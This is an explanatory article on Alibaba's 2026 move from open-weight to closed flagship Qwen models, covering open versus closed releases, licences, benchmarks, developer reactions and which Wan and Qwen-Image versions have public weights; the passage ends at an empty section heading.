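# Alibaba's move to closed flagship Qwen models in April 2026, and what other Chinese AI labs did

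## What open and closed models are, and how Qwen was released before April 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. It is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Between 30 March and 20 April 2026, Alibaba released its strongest new Qwen models as closed models, available only as online services. In August 2026 it let anyone download its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but in November it kept the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed.

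Before April 2026, Alibaba released most of its models openly but kept several of the best closed, so the April change was a less sharp break than Qwen's reputation for openness suggests. Explaining that history requires a few terms, most of which can be illustrated with one model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026.

### Weights and parameters

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers, so whatever the model learns from its training text is stored in them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the training text for the Qwen team's 2025 models at about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the weights and some freely available software to run them has the model.

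The example model's name includes its size. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, lists 397 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Only some are active because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen3 generation had 128 experts and used 8 for each token.

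All 397 billion parameters have to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts from the current one. The 17 billion used for each token, about 4% of the total, determine the amount of arithmetic per token and therefore much of the speed and price. Alibaba Cloud measured the model generating text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max, its closed model of more than a trillion parameters, with a context of 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Some of that gain came from a method of relating each token to earlier ones that takes less computation.

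The model is still large. In *Qwen3.5*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) recorded a download of 807 gigabytes, roughly two bytes per weight. Unsloth, a company that compresses models by storing each weight less precisely, offered versions of between 94 and 462 gigabytes, but even the smallest is too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

### Open weights, open source and licences

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Alibaba and much of the press loosely call such models "open source". In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, Gu Yekai acknowledges that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights. Open-source software comes with the source code, from which a programmer can rebuild the program. The equivalent for a model would include the training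 data and training code. Alibaba published neither for Qwen3.5, so users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an analysis on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

What users may do with a downloaded model depends on its licence. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came under Apache 2.0, which, as the technology site The Decoder noted, allows commercial use and modification. Lawyers call such licences permissive because they impose almost no conditions. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), most sizes in that earlier generation also came under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models did not. The 72-billion model was the largest available for download, so the stricter terms applied to the open model that companies would have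 wanted most.

A closed, or proprietary, model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Customers use it through a chat app or an API, which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. API use is billed by the token. In September 2025 Alibaba charged $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3-Max in Singapore, and less in Beijing. Open models can be hosted too. Alibaba sells hosted access to models whose weights it has published, and anyone else with the hardware can do the same. Willison, for example, tried the open Qwen3.5 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. A hosted-only model is one that is not available any other way.

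### What a download permits

A user who has a model's weights can run it privately. A hospital or bank can run it on a machine in its own building and send no text to an outside company. VentureBeat, a technology news site, raised this privacy concern about the preview of Qwen3-Max, advising businesses to consider their compliance duties before sending sensitive data through an external API. The benefit is less direct for very large models, because few organisations can afford the hardware. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI analysis, pointed out that the rest can still choose among competing hosts, including any that retain no customer data.

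Users can also fine-tune an open model, or train it further on their own material. AI Singapore fine-tuned an open Qwen model to build Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 for the languages of Southeast Asia, and the display maker BOE built a model for its factories using Chinese open-weight models and its own production data. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service and set the terms. Alibaba did not offer this for its older hosted flagship. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *qwen-max* lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

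Inspecting a model matters mostly to researchers. If they have the weights, they can record what happens inside the network as it processes a sentence, change part of the network and see the effect. An API gives them only the output and whatever else the provider chooses to return.

Finally, a downloaded model stays the same, and nobody can withdraw it once it is on a user's disk. The qwen-max documentation says that Alibaba upgrades the model on a rolling basis and that customers who want a fixed version should ask for a dated snapshot, which works only as long as the provider keeps serving it. Alibaba's own engineers ran into this limit when they relied on another company's closed model. The notes to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* explain that the benchmark VITA-Bench officially uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade answers, but that model was no longer available, so the engineers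 used a later Claude model instead.

The provider of a hosted model also decides which features are available in each region. Alibaba offered web search and function calling (the ability to operate other software) for qwen-max in Beijing but not for the same model in Singapore, where input tokens cost nearly five times as much. But many businesses still choose an API because they don't need the hardware or engineers to run a model themselves.

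### Releases up to February 2026

Across four generations, Alibaba released open Qwen models in a wide range of sizes and sold closed ones alongside them, but the quality of the closed models relative to the open ones changed.

| Generation | Weights published | Available only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (2024) | 0.5 to 110 billion parameters | Qwen-Max-0428 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024 to early 2025) | 0.5 to 72 billion | Turbo, Plus and Max |
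| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6 to 235 billion, with vision and speech models | Max; some speech models |
| Qwen3.5 (to early March 2026) | 0.8 to 397 billion | Plus and Flash, hosted versions of open models |

In the Qwen2.5 generation, the better model, Qwen2.5-Plus, was closed. The technical report describes it and Qwen2.5-Turbo as proprietary, and Plus beat the open 72-billion-parameter model on 9 of 13 benchmarks. Alibaba gave Plus's size only later, in a comparison table for Qwen3, as 271 billion parameters, with 37 billion active.

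Qwen3, in spring 2025, was the most open of the launches. The team released every model in the initial set under Apache 2.0, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, which it called the flagship. Developers could download the best Qwen model on permissive terms until September, when Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the company described the model as its largest and most capable to date and directed readers to the API and the Qwen Chat website.

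Alibaba released both open and closed models that same month. It published Qwen3-VL, which handles images and video, and Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound, both under Apache 2.0. Willison noted that on the day Qwen3-Omni appeared, the team also announced Qwen3-TTS-Flash, a speech synthesis model available only through an API.

How much users lost by not having Qwen3-Max is debatable. Alibaba's tests placed it above the open 235-billion-parameter model, but *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the time, reported that it scored just behind that model on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

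Qwen3-Max had lost any lead over Qwen's open models by 16 February 2026, when Alibaba (2026) announced the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and presented it as matching the much larger closed model. Alibaba's launch scores roughly support this. Compared with the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max, the open model scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (76.4 to 75.3), and much higher on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line (52.5 to 22.5). It scored slightly lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (28.7 to 30.2). These are Alibaba's own measurements of models it has since surpassed, and they are included only to show that an open Qwen model had caught up with the closed flagship.

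Seven smaller models followed within weeks, ranging from 122 billion parameters down to 0.8 billion (Willison, 2026, *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*). Willison had heard good reports of the 27-billion and 35-billion-parameter models for coding on a Mac with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory. The 2-billion-parameter model took up 4.57 gigabytes, or 1.27 when compressed.

Alibaba's press release gave Qwen3.5-Plus as another name for the 397-billion-parameter model, though Willison at first took it for a separate proprietary one. Junyang Lin, then the technical lead of the Qwen team, explained that Plus was the hosted version of the same model, with web search, a tool for running code, and a context of a million tokens, compared with the 256,000 that the download natively supported. Qwen gives the same account on the model's download page. A customer who disliked Alibaba's prices or terms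 could therefore download the weights and reproduce most of the service elsewhere.

### Which closed flagship came first

Alibaba had released closed Qwen flagships before Qwen3.6-Max-Preview came out on 20 April 2026. Qwen3-Max came out seven months earlier, and at least one other closed flagship came before that.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, during the excitement over the Chinese company DeepSeek and its R1 model. *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025), an article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, described Qwen2.5-Max as closed source, unlike the other Qwen models. Liu, writing for Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, also called it Alibaba Cloud's "latest proprietary large language model".

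*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the Max models from January 2025, but an earlier Qwen post introduces Qwen-Max-0428, whose name suggests a date of 28 April 2024. In that post, the team says it had open-sourced models of up to 110 billion parameters, then presents this larger one, available through a demo, an API and an app. It scored 8.96 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, only slightly above the 8.88 of the team's largest open model. So at least two years before April 2026, while developers thought of Qwen as open, Alibaba was already keeping a top model closed.

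Another DeepLearning.AI analysis, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, dates the closure of top-tier Qwen models to late 2025. That is right for the unbroken run that started with Qwen3-Max, leaving aside the near-tie of February 2026, but the analysis omits the earlier closed models. In April, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* accurately described the release as an early preview of "our next proprietary model".

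### What was new in April

The Max preview thus continued an old practice. The departure lay in two other lines, where users had come to expect a download.

Qwen's Omni models take in text, images, sound and video and can answer in speech. Alibaba published the weights of [Qwen2.5-Omni under Apache 2.0] and did the same for Qwen3-Omni.

The first of these had 7 billion parameters and open weights, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, available by API. It was released at the end of March 2026 without weights or a licence, a departure that The Decoder noted in *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*.

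In December 2025 Alibaba announced an improved Omni model in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Omni-Flash-2025-12-01*. Commenters on the forum Hacker News looked for the weights, found only the September files, and concluded that this was a closed update to an open model. Forum posts are thin evidence, but if the commenters were right, Alibaba had begun to withhold the weights of improved Omni models some months before it did so for a whole generation.

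The other line was the large general model, which mattered more to people building on Qwen. In February, "Plus" had meant a hosted copy of a model they could download. Qwen3.6-Plus, released on 2 April, had no downloadable counterpart, so "Plus" again meant a separate closed model, as it had in 2024. Alibaba had begun the Qwen3.5 series by releasing its largest open model, followed by smaller ones. For Qwen3.6, it promised to release only small open models. Alibaba Cloud (2026) said it would support the open-source community with selected models "in developer-friendly sizes".

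## What Alibaba released between 30 March and 22 April 2026

Alibaba released five language and multimodal Qwen models in just over three weeks. It kept three of them closed and published the weights of two smaller ones.

| Model | Date | Weights | Access and price | Previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 30 March | Closed | Chat website; paid API | Qwen3-Omni, open |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Closed | Chat website; API at about $0.28 per million tokens | Qwen3.5-Plus, a hosted version of an open model |
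| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mid-April | Open | Free download; API | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, open |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | Closed | Chat website; API at $1.30 per million input tokens and $7.80 per million output tokens | Qwen3-Max, closed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April | Open | Free download; API | Qwen3.5-27B, open |

The prices for both models come from secondary sources. CinaGroup AI's blog gives the figure for Qwen3.6-Plus without separating input from output, and a Hacker News commenter quoted the Max-Preview prices on the day that model was released. The benchmark scores below date from February to April 2026 and are only of historical interest, because Alibaba has since released newer generations of Qwen.

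### Qwen3.5-Omni, 30 March

Qwen3.5-Omni, the new version of Alibaba's model for text, images, sound and video, has a context window of 256,000 tokens, eight times its predecessor's. That is enough for more than ten hours of audio or about 400 seconds of video at one frame per second. The Decoder reported that the model can transcribe 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects, up from 11 languages and 8 dialects in the previous version.

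Like earlier Omni models, it has two main parts. The Thinker processes the input and writes a text answer, and the Talker turns that answer into speech while the Thinker is still writing. Text and speech tokens accumulate at different rates, and in earlier systems this mismatch led to skipped words and garbled numbers. The Qwen team's fix, called ARIA, puts both kinds of token in one sequence and keeps the speech from running ahead of the text by never letting the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far exceed the ratio for the whole utterance. For audio input, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay before the first sound of 435 milliseconds for the Plus variant and 235 for the lighter Flash.

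The team also reported that the model could write code from spoken instructions and a video clip, although it had not been specifically trained to do so. In one demonstration, it built a working snake game this way.

Alibaba's headline result was that the Plus variant set records across 215 tests. More than nine-tenths of these each measure either translation (156) or speech recognition (43) for a particular language. The comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are more informative. Qwen led by a wide margin on a test of music comprehension (72.4 to 59.6) and narrowly on one of general audio (82.2 to 81.1), while Gemini did better on WorldSense, an audiovisual test (65.5 to 62.8).

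The model came in Plus, Flash and Light variants, which customers could use through the Qwen Chat website and Alibaba's API but could not download.

### Qwen3.6-Plus, 2 April

Three days later Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that also handles images and video. *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) counted it as the company's third proprietary model in three days, after Qwen3.5-Omni and an upgrade to its image generator.

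Alibaba aimed Plus at what it calls agentic coding. Unlike an ordinary coding assistant, which suggests a few lines at a time, an agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug, then reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until the task is done. All that material accumulates in the model's context, which is one reason Alibaba gave Plus a default context of a million tokens.

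The model also came with an API setting called preserve_thinking. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Alibaba's API normally discards the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. With the setting on, the API keeps all of it. Alibaba Cloud recommended this for agents, saying that a model that can see its earlier reasoning makes more consistent decisions and often uses fewer tokens overall because it repeats less reasoning.

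Alibaba made it easy to switch to Plus from a competitor. Its API accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so developers could keep using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Qwen by changing a few settings. Users of Alibaba's coding tool, Qwen Code, got 1,000 free calls a day until Alibaba withdrew the offer. The company also planned to build the model into the Qwen app and Wukong, its platform for automating office work with agents.

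Many developers tried Plus. By 4 April it had topped the daily ranking on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, with more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day, a record for any single model there, according to Eastmoney's *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026). The token count measures how much text the model processed and doesn't show what Alibaba earned from it.

Of the three closed models, Qwen3.6-Plus showed the change from open to closed most clearly. Caixin Global (2026) had described its predecessor in February as a new open-source model. Alibaba did not disclose the size of Qwen3.6-Plus.

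Alibaba's launch charts compared Plus with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had already replaced. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* pointed out that the newer Opus 4.6 beat Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, with a score of 65.4. Some comparisons with Opus 4.5 were also uneven. On SkillsBench, a test of agents, Alibaba took Anthropic's score from the official leaderboard, which covers 87 tasks, but ran the other models on only 78 of them, excluding those that depend on outside services.

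### Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mid-April

Alibaba released the first open model of the generation about two weeks after Plus. Sources differ on the day; noze's *Qwen3.6* gives 17 April. The model has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also sells hosted access to it as qwen3.6-flash.

Most of the improvement over the previous 35-billion-parameter model was in coding. The scores Alibaba Cloud published rose from 40.5 to 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 4.4 to 28.7 on SkillsBench. General knowledge scores hardly changed, falling from 85.3 to 85.2 on the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro and from 22.4 to 21.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

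It also beat Google's open Gemma 4 models of similar size on most of the coding tests, sometimes by suspiciously large margins. On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba recorded 73.4 for its own model and 17.4 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. Alibaba ran that test with its internal agent software, which may have suited Qwen better than Gemma.

The noze article describes the sequence as a consistent pattern of "hosted first, open right after". That is true of the Qwen3.6 family as a whole, but Alibaba did not open Plus, the model it had hosted first. People could not run Plus on their own machines on 2 April, and still could not on 17 April.

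### Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, 20 April

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was the most capable Qwen model to date and, according to Alibaba, still under development. Anyone could try it on the Qwen Studio website. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud described API access as both available and "coming soon", so it was unclear whether customers could use the API yet.

The company reported the top score on six coding benchmarks and gave the size of the gain over Qwen3.6-Plus for three of them.

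| Benchmark | What it tests | Whose | Gain over Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Using packaged instructions to complete tasks | Public | 9.9 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | Public | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | Public | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Difficult repairs to real software | Public | Not stated |
| QwenClawBench | Agent tasks that resemble real users' requests | Alibaba's own | Not stated |
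| QwenWebBench | Building web pages, games and graphics | Alibaba's own | Not stated |

Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) and some other secondary reports put the SciCode gain at 10.8 points, but Alibaba's figure is 6.3. Outside these six tests, Alibaba reported gains of 5.0 points on NL2Repo (another coding benchmark), 2.3 on SuperGPQA (general knowledge), 2.8 on ToolcallFormatIFBench (instruction following) and 5.3 on QwenChineseBench.

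Two of the six wins deserve less weight because Alibaba built the tests. In its notes to the Plus launch, Alibaba Cloud described both QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench as internal, so outsiders could not yet check the results. For QwenWebBench, software displays what each model builds, an AI judge compares the results, and each model gets a chess-style rating. Qwen models do not always rate highest. In the table for the 35-billion-parameter model, the larger Gemma 4 had a rating of 1197, compared with 1068 for Qwen3.5-27B.

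Alibaba's choice of models for comparison matters more. Judging by the discussion on Hacker News, its chart included Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but no OpenAI model. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by then. Max-Preview scored 65.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same score The Decoder had reported for Opus 4.6 earlier that month. If Alibaba had included Opus 4.6, it could probably have reported only a tie on that test, though the two companies may have run it differently.

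Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on the same day. A commenter who compared the two announcements found only two benchmarks in common, and Kimi was slightly ahead of Alibaba's model on both: 66.8 to 65.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 58.6 to 57.3 on SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is rough, because Alibaba had been correcting what it considered faulty tasks in that benchmark before testing its other April models.

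Kimi was also cheaper, at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens. If the commenter's price for Max-Preview is right, Alibaba was charging 30% more for output than it had for Qwen3-Max in Singapore the previous September. Alibaba lets customers reuse context they have already sent, but another developer complained that the stored copy expires within minutes. The model then has to process everything again, so long coding sessions could cost more than customers would expect from the list price.

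Max-Preview had a smaller context window than Plus, the model below it. Doolpa gives the figure as 260,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Plus had. Max-Preview also supported preserve_thinking. Doolpa lists this feature as new, but Alibaba had introduced it with Plus and also included it in its open April models.

### Qwen3.6-27B, 22 April

Two days after the closed preview, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, again under Apache 2.0. It is a dense model, so it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* describes it as "at the scale the community has been asking for most".

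Alibaba's main claim was that this model beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its open flagship from February, on every major coding benchmark. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified (77.2 to 76.2) and large on SkillsBench (48.2 to 30.0). The Decoder was slightly more cautious, saying the model won on nearly every coding benchmark.

The difference in size was at least as important for anyone with ordinary hardware. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, noted that the full download is 55.6 gigabytes, compared with 807 for the February flagship. He ran a compressed version of 16.8 gigabytes on his own machine. The 27-billion-parameter model needs less memory than the 397-billion one but does more arithmetic for each token, because it uses all its parameters while the larger model uses only 17 billion at a time. The 35-billion-parameter model, with 3 billion active, does far less arithmetic and should run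 much faster on the same machine, but it scored lower on the coding tests.

### How far the open models trailed the closed ones

Alibaba ran many of the same tests on all its April models, so the open ones give a rough idea of what it was withholding. Scores for both Max-Preview and the open models are available on two tests. The Hacker News commenter took the Max-Preview scores from Alibaba's announcement.

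| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 51.5 | 49.5 |

The best open model was thus about 6 points behind Max-Preview on one test and 4 on the other. It was closer to Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored about 61.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 if we subtract Max-Preview's 3.8-point gain over it. That is 2.3 points above the open model, which anyone could download less than three weeks after Plus came out. This comparison is fairly sound because Alibaba's notes list the same settings for that test on Plus and both open models.

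On this evidence, people who wrote code with a Qwen model on their own computer lost little in April. They got a model that was better than the February flagship and needed a fraction of the memory.

But both tests measure coding, where Alibaba had improved its small models most. A small model has less room to store facts, and the gap in knowledge was wider than in coding. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new 35-billion-parameter model scored 21.4, while the 397-billion-parameter one had scored 28.7 in February. The people worst affected were therefore those with servers large enough to run the February flagship, such as companies hosting it for others. The Qwen3.5 series had eight open models, including two with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters. By 22 April the Qwen3.6 series had two open models, and neither was a direct successor to those larger ones.

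### Alibaba's reasons

Alibaba Cloud said it kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed because of low demand, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by the Korean site DigitalToday. The company said download figures on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, showed that the Omni series was less popular with developers than other Qwen models.

That may well be true, although Qwen3-Omni started strongly. In September 2025 one version of it topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. A model can trend after a burst of attention and still have few total downloads. The explanation works less well for April's releases as a whole, because it can't apply to Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen's language models are very popular. Alibaba Cloud said in April that the family had been downloaded more than a billion times and that developers had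 made more than 200,000 derivative models from it.

Size is another possible reason. The Omni model had grown from 30 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, too many for a home computer or a single ordinary server, so few developers would have run the largest version themselves. But other companies hosted the 397-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published six weeks earlier, and they could have hosted this one too. Size also doesn't obviously explain why Alibaba withheld the Flash variant, which the technical report describes as substantially different in scale from Plus.

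For people who wanted open models, Alibaba Cloud promised smaller models in "developer-friendly sizes". Its technical post on Qwen3.6-Plus said they would arrive within days. Alibaba released the 35-billion and 27-billion-parameter models a little later than promised. It never said that it would open Plus or Max.

Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote in a post on X, reported by Hwang, that building a flagship with the best possible performance always came first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent. These priorities explain why the small models came later, but not why the large ones stayed closed.

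Outside observers mostly attributed the change to money. Ding wrote that closed models gave Alibaba more control and let it charge more users directly, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gave the same motive for Chinese labs in general. This motive explains which models Alibaba closed better than low downloads or model size does, since Alibaba closed the models that businesses were most likely to pay for and gave away ones that cost it fewer sales.

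Alibaba made the same division again in late 2026. It kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In December it opened a model with the same parameter counts as April's first open release, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

### How developers reacted

The launch of Qwen3.6-Plus drew an angry response on Hacker News. The site's users are hardly representative of Alibaba's customers, but many of them run models themselves. Several had supported Chinese labs because the labs published their weights. One wrote that they had no reason to switch to a closed Chinese model that was weaker than its American rivals. Others found the anger naive and argued that the free models had always been advertising. One user correctly noted that Alibaba had released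 closed Qwen models before.

The announcement gave no sizes for the "smaller" variants, so it was unclear what Alibaba still intended to publish. One commenter asked whether the variants might include a model of about 300 billion parameters. The comparison with Opus 4.5 annoyed some commenters. One called it an attempt to deceive, while another thought it reasonable for Alibaba to show which model it had matched, even if that model was no longer the best.

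Many commenters were happy to pay for a hosted Chinese model if it was cheap enough. A Canadian said they would welcome one as an alternative to paying American companies. Opinions of the models varied. One developer found Qwen3.6-Plus worse than Qwen3.5-Plus in the same coding tool because it got stuck in reasoning loops. In the later discussion of Max-Preview, a graphics programmer said Qwen had given correct mathematics where Claude and Gemini had been misleading.

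Two comments in that discussion also suggested practical obstacles to selling Qwen as a service. One commenter had been trying for a week to subscribe to Alibaba's coding plan but always found it sold out. Another knew every downloadable Qwen3.5 model and the one open Qwen3.6 model, but had only just heard of Plus.

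## Image and video models offered without downloadable weights

Alibaba had begun to close its image and video models before it closed Qwen3.6-Plus. The two main families are Wan, which dates from 2023 and mostly generates video, and Qwen-Image, which generates and edits still images. Alibaba last published the weights of a main Wan video model in July 2025 and those of a general Qwen-Image model in December 2025.

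On 1 April, between the releases of Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba launched two image models in its Wan family, Wan2.7-Image and a Pro version (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Users can supply up to nine reference pictures, get up to twelve images in return, and specify colours by exact code and proportion. Alibaba offered both models through the Wan website and Model Studio, its platform for hosted models, and did not mention weights in the announcement.

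When Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus, it promised to release smaller open versions. SuanNi, a community for AI developers, wrote in an overview of the three launches that this plan covered all three models, but it probably did not. In August there was still no open Wan 2.7 model of any size.

### The report about Civitai

On 9 April, Jordamøn (2026) wrote in *The open-source runway* that newer Qwen image and Wan video models had been appearing on Civitai but not on Hugging Face. Civitai is a commercial site where people share custom image models and the pictures they make with them. Hugging Face is where Alibaba normally publishes weights. Read literally, this would mean that Alibaba was giving files to one site and withholding them from the other.

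The claim rests on this one newsletter, and a later passage in it suggests the opposite. In that passage, Jordamøn wrote that the models available on sites like Civitai were users' fine-tunes and compressed copies of Alibaba's older open models. The newsletter also misstates the order of the April releases, so its wording may not be reliable.

The confusion is understandable because Civitai both hosts files for download and runs a generator, where users pay in the site's own currency to make images and video without downloading anything. An open model can be available both ways. According to a copy on Diffus, Civitai's page for the open Wan 2.2 exists mainly to host the files that the generator uses. Civitai has no files to host for a closed model, so it can only pass the user's request to a company that runs the model.

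Civitai's change log, reposted in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), shows how the site handles closed models. In late August it added Wan 3.0 "in the generator", with a choice of resolution and clips of 2 to 30 seconds. It did the same with Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. It also replaced version 3.0 of Google's Veo with 3.1 because the old version's addresses had been retired, which can happen only when someone else runs the model. Civitai's image filter has a category for base models that are "only used for generation".

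These notes start in August, so they don't show what Civitai listed in April. But other companies were already offering the new Wan models this way:

- RunDiffusion (2026), another commercial image site, added Wan 2.7 for use on the site on 8 April, the day before the newsletter.
- ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows, offered Wan 2.7 as a "partner node", according to ComfyUI's *April Wrapped*. A partner node sends that step of the work to an outside service.
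- Cloudflare's *Wan 2.6 Image* labels the previous version "Proxied", and the picture in Cloudflare's sample response is stored on Alibaba's servers.

So "appearing on Civitai" most likely meant that users could pay to generate content on the site through Alibaba's API or a reseller. Any files there would have been derivatives of older models, and either way the newer models were closed.

### Which versions have public weights

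| Model | Released | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | Early 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 18 August 2025 | Yes |
| Wan 2.5 | About September 2025 | No |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | Yes |
| Wan 2.6 | About December 2025 | No |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | No sign of them by May 2026 |
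| Wan 2.7 | April 2026 | No |
| Wan-Dancer-14B | 17 July 2026 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 6 August 2026 (beta) | No |
| Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B | 7 August 2026 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 2026 | No; release judged unlikely |

Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) provides the best evidence on Wan. It reports that on 20 August none of the Wan team's 27 model pages on Hugging Face or 6 code repositories on GitHub had a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to these models, so it gains if readers conclude that they have to pay, but anyone can repeat the check in a minute. The dates given here for versions 2.5 and 2.6 are approximate because Atlas Cloud could not trace them to Alibaba. 叶's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026) covered the Wan 3.0 beta for the newspaper National Business Daily, which had reported the launch of Wan2.7-Video on 3 April.

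More than 100 developers supported a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, but Alibaba did not release them. Atlas Cloud found websites claiming that Alibaba had opened Wan 3.0, with 4K output, in April 2026. The model did not enter public beta until August, and Alibaba's price list for it includes no resolution above 1080p.

Alibaba still publishes some Wan models, mostly for narrower jobs. Wan2.2-Animate-2 makes a character copy the movements in another video, and Wan-Dancer turns music into dance. Because Wan2.2-Animate-2 is open, the chipmaker Nvidia can offer it for trial and describe it, in *Wan2.2-Animate-2*, as ready for commercial use. According to Atlas Cloud, Alibaba sells the general video generators and gives away specialised tools to keep developers interested. That explanation fits most of the releases, but Hugging Face's *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, a community post, lists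 two other specialised models from July, one for music and one for live video, that came out only as papers.

Qwen-Image stayed open for longer. The first version had 20 billion parameters, and the team followed it with open updates for editing images and generating more realistic people. PromptHero's *Qwen-Image-2512* links to the December 2025 update on Hugging Face and to a compressed copy of the model file on Civitai.

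In February 2026, the team launched Qwen-Image-2.0 without weights. It had released the first version's weights on launch day. Qwen (2025) lists the first model and its weights on the same day, and Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, recorded a 54-gigabyte download that day. The Decoder, however, reported that users on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home were not worried about Qwen-Image-2.0, because the first version's weights had supposedly come out about a month after launch.

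The new version was also much smaller, at 7 billion parameters. A home computer can handle a model of about that size, so size cannot explain why Alibaba kept this one closed, though it might help explain the decision on Qwen3.5-Omni. In May the team published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) without releasing the model's weights. One reader asked whether the model would ever be open, and another put the chance at 50%. For the next version, Alibaba at first limited even API access to invited customers, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*.

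### What users lose without the weights

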